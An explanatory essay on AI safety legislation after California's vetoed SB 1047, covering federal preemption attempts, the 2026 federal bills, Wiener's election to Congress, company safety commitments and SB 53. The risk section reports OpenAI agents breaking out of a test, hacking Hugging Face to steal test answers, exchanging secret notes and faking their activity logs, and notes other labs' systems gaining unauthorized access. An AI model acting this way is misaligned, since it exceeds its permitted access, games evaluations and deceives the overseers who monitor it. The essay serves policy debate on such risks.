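In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Wiener and more than 30 other California legislators from both parties objected in a letter to House leaders and the state's members of Congress. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan published the letter in *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation*. The legislators accepted that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable and said they would support targeted federal rules for high-risk systems. But they called a blanket ban "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional", citing a Supreme Court ruling that Congress cannot order states not to legislate. The constitutional claim was debatable, because the same ruling lets Congress preempt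 state law when it regulates private parties itself.

Every House Democrat, including Pelosi, Lofgren and Khanna, voted against the budget bill. Since the bill was mostly about taxes and spending, we can infer little from that vote about their views on state AI laws. The Senate's vote is better evidence. After a compromise on the moratorium collapsed, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to MultiState. That left states free to regulate AI, which Congress had not done.

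Trump tried again by executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws the administration disliked. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Wiener's new transparency law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 as planned. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that at a Washington conference that February, Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing as well. In Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption*, he also complained that the earlier proposals were so broad that they would have blocked state laws against deepfake pornography.

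In 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo asked California to make room for a federal law that they said Congress was working on. The moratorium, by contrast, would have blocked state regulation without putting any federal safety rules in its place.

### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress then started writing the kind of law that SB 1047's opponents had said should come from Washington. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as one of a growing number of such proposals. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. In return, it would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation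 Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and one safety group said it did too little about advanced AI.

In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described another House bill, H.R. 9925, as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. A Senate draft went further in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have placed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it too would have overridden state AI laws. That month, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do it quickly.

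As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. No federal statute requires the developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks, publish a safety plan or hold back a dangerous release. More than two years after the exchange of letters, Wiener's prediction that Congress would not act soon has proved right.

His own view of preemption has become less clear. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarized in Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), he opposed broad federal preemption because states serve as laboratories. That is compatible with his 2024 offer to welcome preemption by a strong federal law if he only means to resist weak ones. But states could serve as laboratories under a strong federal law too, so his reason would also count against the preemption he offered to welcome. In February he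 had said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, though not necessarily the only one. The Senate draft offered much stronger powers than SB 1047 but would have taken away the states' powers, so he would have had to choose between the two.

Khanna has moved closer to Wiener's position since 2024. He has proposed legislation to create a federal AI regulator, and Wiener now cites that proposal as a model for the regulator he wants.

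### Wiener's election to Congress

Wiener began his campaign for Pelosi's seat in October 2025, before she had said whether she would run again (Broadband Breakfast, *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat*, 2025). In November 2026 he defeated Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). He takes the seat in January.

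The endorsement does not show that Pelosi was still fighting over SB 1047. Chan also favored regulating AI, and she supported a data center moratorium that Wiener opposed. She differed from him mainly in doubting the technology itself, which she told Mission Local "might turn out to be a tech bubble". AI money did become an issue in the race. Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic, put more than $3 million into supporting Wiener. According to Newsroom America, Wiener rejected criticism of this money and said the group backed him because he was the first American legislator to get AI regulation passed.

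*AI That Benefits Everyone*, Scott Wiener's campaign platform on AI, proposed much of SB 1047 at the federal level. It called for a civilian regulator, minimum safety standards that independent third parties would check, steep fines, and protection for whistleblowers. Courts could stop a company's AI development if it repeatedly and willfully broke the rules. The platform also said that Congress had done "absolutely nothing to govern" AI, although it mentioned one narrow deepfake law, evidently the Take It Down Act. The claim is too broad for AI in general but accurate for the safety of frontier models.

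On December 3, 2026, after the election, Wiener said that Congress should take "very strong action" on AI in its first 100 days (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wants to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, until strong guardrails exist, and perhaps permanently. He would also cap the computing power that companies devote to research, development and training, and steer computing power toward consumer products and safety research. The cap would restrict the leading companies far more than anything in SB 1047, which he had defended to Lofgren in 2024 as a modest bill that did not require a license.

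Wiener hopes to join a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. But Pho (2026) points out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* that he will be a freshman, though the new Democratic majority seems ready to regulate AI comprehensively. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also get past the president, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has called worries about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax", and Wiener describes himself as only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress can rein in the technology.

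## The evidence on risks, company promises and economic harm

In August 2024, Wiener expected AI models to become dangerous soon, and Lofgren expected regulation to drive companies away. Neither prediction could be settled by the wording of SB 1047 or the record of Congress. As of December 2026, there is better evidence, particularly about the dangers.

### Whether the risks were hypothetical

Lofgren cited one paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), to support her view that there was little scientific evidence of catastrophic danger. Kapoor and colleagues examined the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the danger they add to what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible. For example, a chatbot that recites facts about a pathogen adds little risk if anyone can look up the same facts online.

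They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left out part of the analysis needed to show a marginal risk. In their own two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They also cited two studies in which a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack.

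The paper therefore supported Lofgren's view that deepfakes were the better-documented harm. It gave weaker support for calling the larger dangers hypothetical. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, and they expected the risk to change as models improved. They were also writing about open models such as Llama 2, which they estimated cost around $6 million to train. SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million, and a lack of evidence about Llama 2 is a poor guide to the risks of those models.

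Wiener's own evidence was mostly expert opinion. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* he cited a New York Times column and a Bloomberg article, and quoted an expert who had tested one of the models and thought such tools had gone "from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". He also cited OpenAI's 2023 documentation for GPT-4 and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as showing that both companies saw such weapons as a potential threat. NIST had advised developers to test for the same capabilities. Wiener claimed too much when he called this "substantial evidence", because it showed that informed people thought the danger was growing but not that any model had yet made possible an attack that would otherwise have failed.

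Senator Scott Wiener's warning about biological weapons is still a forecast, but it has more evidence behind it than in 2024. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts with three leaders, including Fei-Fei Li, whose advice Pelosi had recommended in her statement against the bill. Wiener's office quotes the group's June 2025 report in *What They Are Saying*. The group found more evidence than in its March draft that AI models add to the risk of novices making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it saw "concerning capability jumps" in the companies' own reporting. That May, Anthropic had released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic training to make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a new product in July. Neither company had proved that its model could do this, and no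 mass-casualty attack carried out with AI's help has come to light since.

Some of what Wiener warned about hacking, however, has begun to happen. By the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a model that could complete expert-level hacking tasks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had exploited a software flaw during an internal test, gained access to the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Mission Local, the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret notes, about 700 joined the attack, and they faked parts of their activity logs. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety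 Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in early September, its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale.

Ziosi and twelve colleagues concluded in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that formerly hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns". One of the twelve, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had led Newsom's expert group with Li, so the report is not a wholly independent check on that group's work. But it cites specific events, including models that found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues had rated the danger from automated searches for such flaws as low, partly because they assumed that defenders would keep the better tools. The OpenAI incident shows how far the underlying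 capability has come, but it involved a company's own agents, so it doesn't measure the added risk of open-weight models, which Kapoor and colleagues were assessing.

Wiener told Mission Local that critics had dismissed the risks as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". Events only partly support this claim. In his 2024 letter to Lofgren, he had said that "Terminator"-style risks were not the bill's focus. The events of 2026 were closer to that scenario, since no criminal or foreign government directed the agents. The bill covered serious harm from a model acting with little human oversight, so its drafters had taken more account of this risk than Wiener did in his letter. But the damage in 2026 was far smaller than the bill's definition of critical harm required.

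Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna did not dispute the danger, and he wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successes), which he blames for the incident. On the day of the veto, Lofgren had said in a statement from House Science Committee Democrats that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". That standard is reasonable for frequent, small-scale harms, but the most convincing data on a rare catastrophe would arrive too late. Companies hold much of the earlier evidence, which is a reason to make them disclose it.

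### What the companies had promised

Wiener's main reply to Pelosi, as printed in The Voice of San Francisco, was that "each and every one" of the large labs had "repeatedly" promised to run the tests in SB 1047. In an earlier letter to Lofgren, he had named two occasions, at the White House and in Seoul.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration (White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). They agreed to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, and to let outsiders do so, before major public releases. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called for particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, and whether a model could copy itself. It applied only to models more powerful than any then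 released. It also covered discrimination, which Lofgren thought SB 1047 neglected.

The promises made in Seoul in May 2024 went further. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organizations agreed to assess severe risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. They would, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Meta, which opposed SB 1047, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

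So "each and every one" is accurate for the American companies building the largest models at the time, but "repeatedly" is wrong for xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments and had made its promise in Seoul only three months earlier. Gandhi, who mentioned only the White House commitments, more carefully wrote that "many of the top labs" had agreed.

The claim that the companies had promised the tests "that SB 1047 requires" was less accurate. In Seoul, each company kept the right to choose its own thresholds and to change its approach later, as long as it explained why. SB 1047 defined critical harm in law and let a court decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care to prevent it. Neither the Seoul promises nor the White House ones included a way to shut down a model, a deadline for reporting accidents to a government, or a penalty. Both included outside evaluation,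 but AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the White House document did not explain who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

A company could therefore intend to run the tests and still object to SB 1047 because it did not want a court to judge how well it had run them. Wiener's office said the bill "codifies commitments" that the largest companies had made. This described the testing fairly but omitted the enforcement, which the companies had most reason to fear.

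The White House document did, however, support Wiener's view that enforcement was needed. It described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies that signed them intended them to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

The OpenAI incident also supports him because outsiders could learn only what the company let them see. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate but limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At its request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from January 2026. An annual audit might not have caught the agents in time, but OpenAI could not have refused one.

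### The call for a pacing agreement

On September 3, 2026, Wiener and four state legislators from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). Under the framework, the companies would slow the development of more capable models until progress on safety had caught up, and third parties would verify that they were doing so.

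This seems to conflict with Wiener's letter to Lofgren, in which he wrote that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments". A pacing agreement would also be voluntary, and the statement mentions no penalty for breaking it. Unlike the earlier promises, though, it would include independent verification, which would let outsiders find out whether a company was cheating. Because the agreement would be joint, each company could also slow down more easily without losing ground to the others. An agreement among competitors to limit what they develop might raise antitrust problems, which the statement does not discuss.

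The legislators wrote that the agreement would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. But they also called coordinated efforts of this kind "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe. In 2024 Wiener had argued that California should act because Congress was too slow. By September 2026 he seems to have concluded that state legislatures were too slow as well. He did not ask for a complete pause, telling Mission Local that countless open models were already freely available, many of them from overseas. Lofgren and Eshoo had made a similar argument about open-weight models in 2024.

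### Whether companies would leave

Lofgren predicted that companies would incorporate elsewhere or simply not release their models in California. Her one example was Meta's decision in July 2024 to keep its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the European Union because of what she called Europe's "precautionary rules". Meta did withhold those models, and its license for Llama 4 in 2025 still excluded companies based in the EU, but it continued to do business in Europe. The case shows that a company may withhold a product when it dislikes or cannot predict the rules, but it doesn't support the idea that companies would move away.

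Wiener replied that the bill's duties applied to any company doing business in California. That was a good answer to the threat to incorporate in another state, but it didn't address the threat to withhold models, which is a way of not doing business in California. Supporters responded to that threat by pointing to the size of the market, and Gandhi argued that giving up the world's fifth-largest economy was not "a sensible business calculation".

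Wiener's other argument was that similar warnings had been wrong before. When OpenAI also warned that companies would leave, he called this a "tired argument" that the industry had made about California's data privacy law, "with that fear never materializing" (Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024)). His letter to Lofgren made the same comparison without citing any evidence. California did remain the center of the industry. In June 2025 the Governor of California (2025) counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. But the privacy law mainly governs what companies do with personal data, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing its most valuable product. The industry's mistaken warning in 2018 is a reason to distrust its later predictions, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a stricter law.

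Gandhi also quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon Valley, who wrote that the region would not disappear "because of reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". Lofgren could have agreed with this and still opposed SB 1047, because she disputed that the bill was reasonable and that its burden was small.

### What SB 53 can tell us

Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody could test these forecasts directly. The nearest substitute is SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which has applied to the same companies since January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final text is in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the penalties are in the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

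| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations for over $100 million | Those that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Required and published | Required and published |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban |
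| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required, but companies must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Care over copies that others alter | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
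| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

Since SB 53 took effect, no major developer appears to have left California or withheld a model from Californians because of it. This is evidence against the broad claim that any safety law for the largest models would drive companies away, although leaving would now achieve less because New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois requires outside audits. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 has neither of the provisions that Lofgren thought would do the damage, which were the shutdown requirement and the responsibility for other people's misuse of open-weight models. SB 53's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, since the attorney general can seek a penalty when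 a company breaks its own safety plan even if nobody has been harmed.

Companies have done at least some of what SB 53 requires. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, Anthropic published a plan written for the law in December 2025 and OpenAI did so in May 2026, and both kept separate voluntary policies that they can revise freely. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers still write most of the required disclosures themselves.

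In the first serious test of SB 53, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at the same hearing that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law treats a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or injury. Another clause, which might seem to cover the faked activity logs, applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit such behavior and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. When the bill was awaiting Newsom's signature, Wiener's office had described it as requiring companies to report "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", which gave readers little sign of these limits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell,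 2025) reported at the time that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right about its reporting requirement. The bill's definition of a safety incident did not require an injury. It included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have argued that stealing test answers raised no such risk.

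Some former opponents have since changed their position. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has called for a stronger SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations came out on November 18. They would have the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut a model down, but it gave the state no emergency power to order a shutdown. Alondra Nelson, one of the four outside experts who advised on the plan, co-wrote the paper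 that Lofgren had cited against the bill. If the legislature enacts these recommendations, it will become much clearer whether strict rules drive AI companies out of California.
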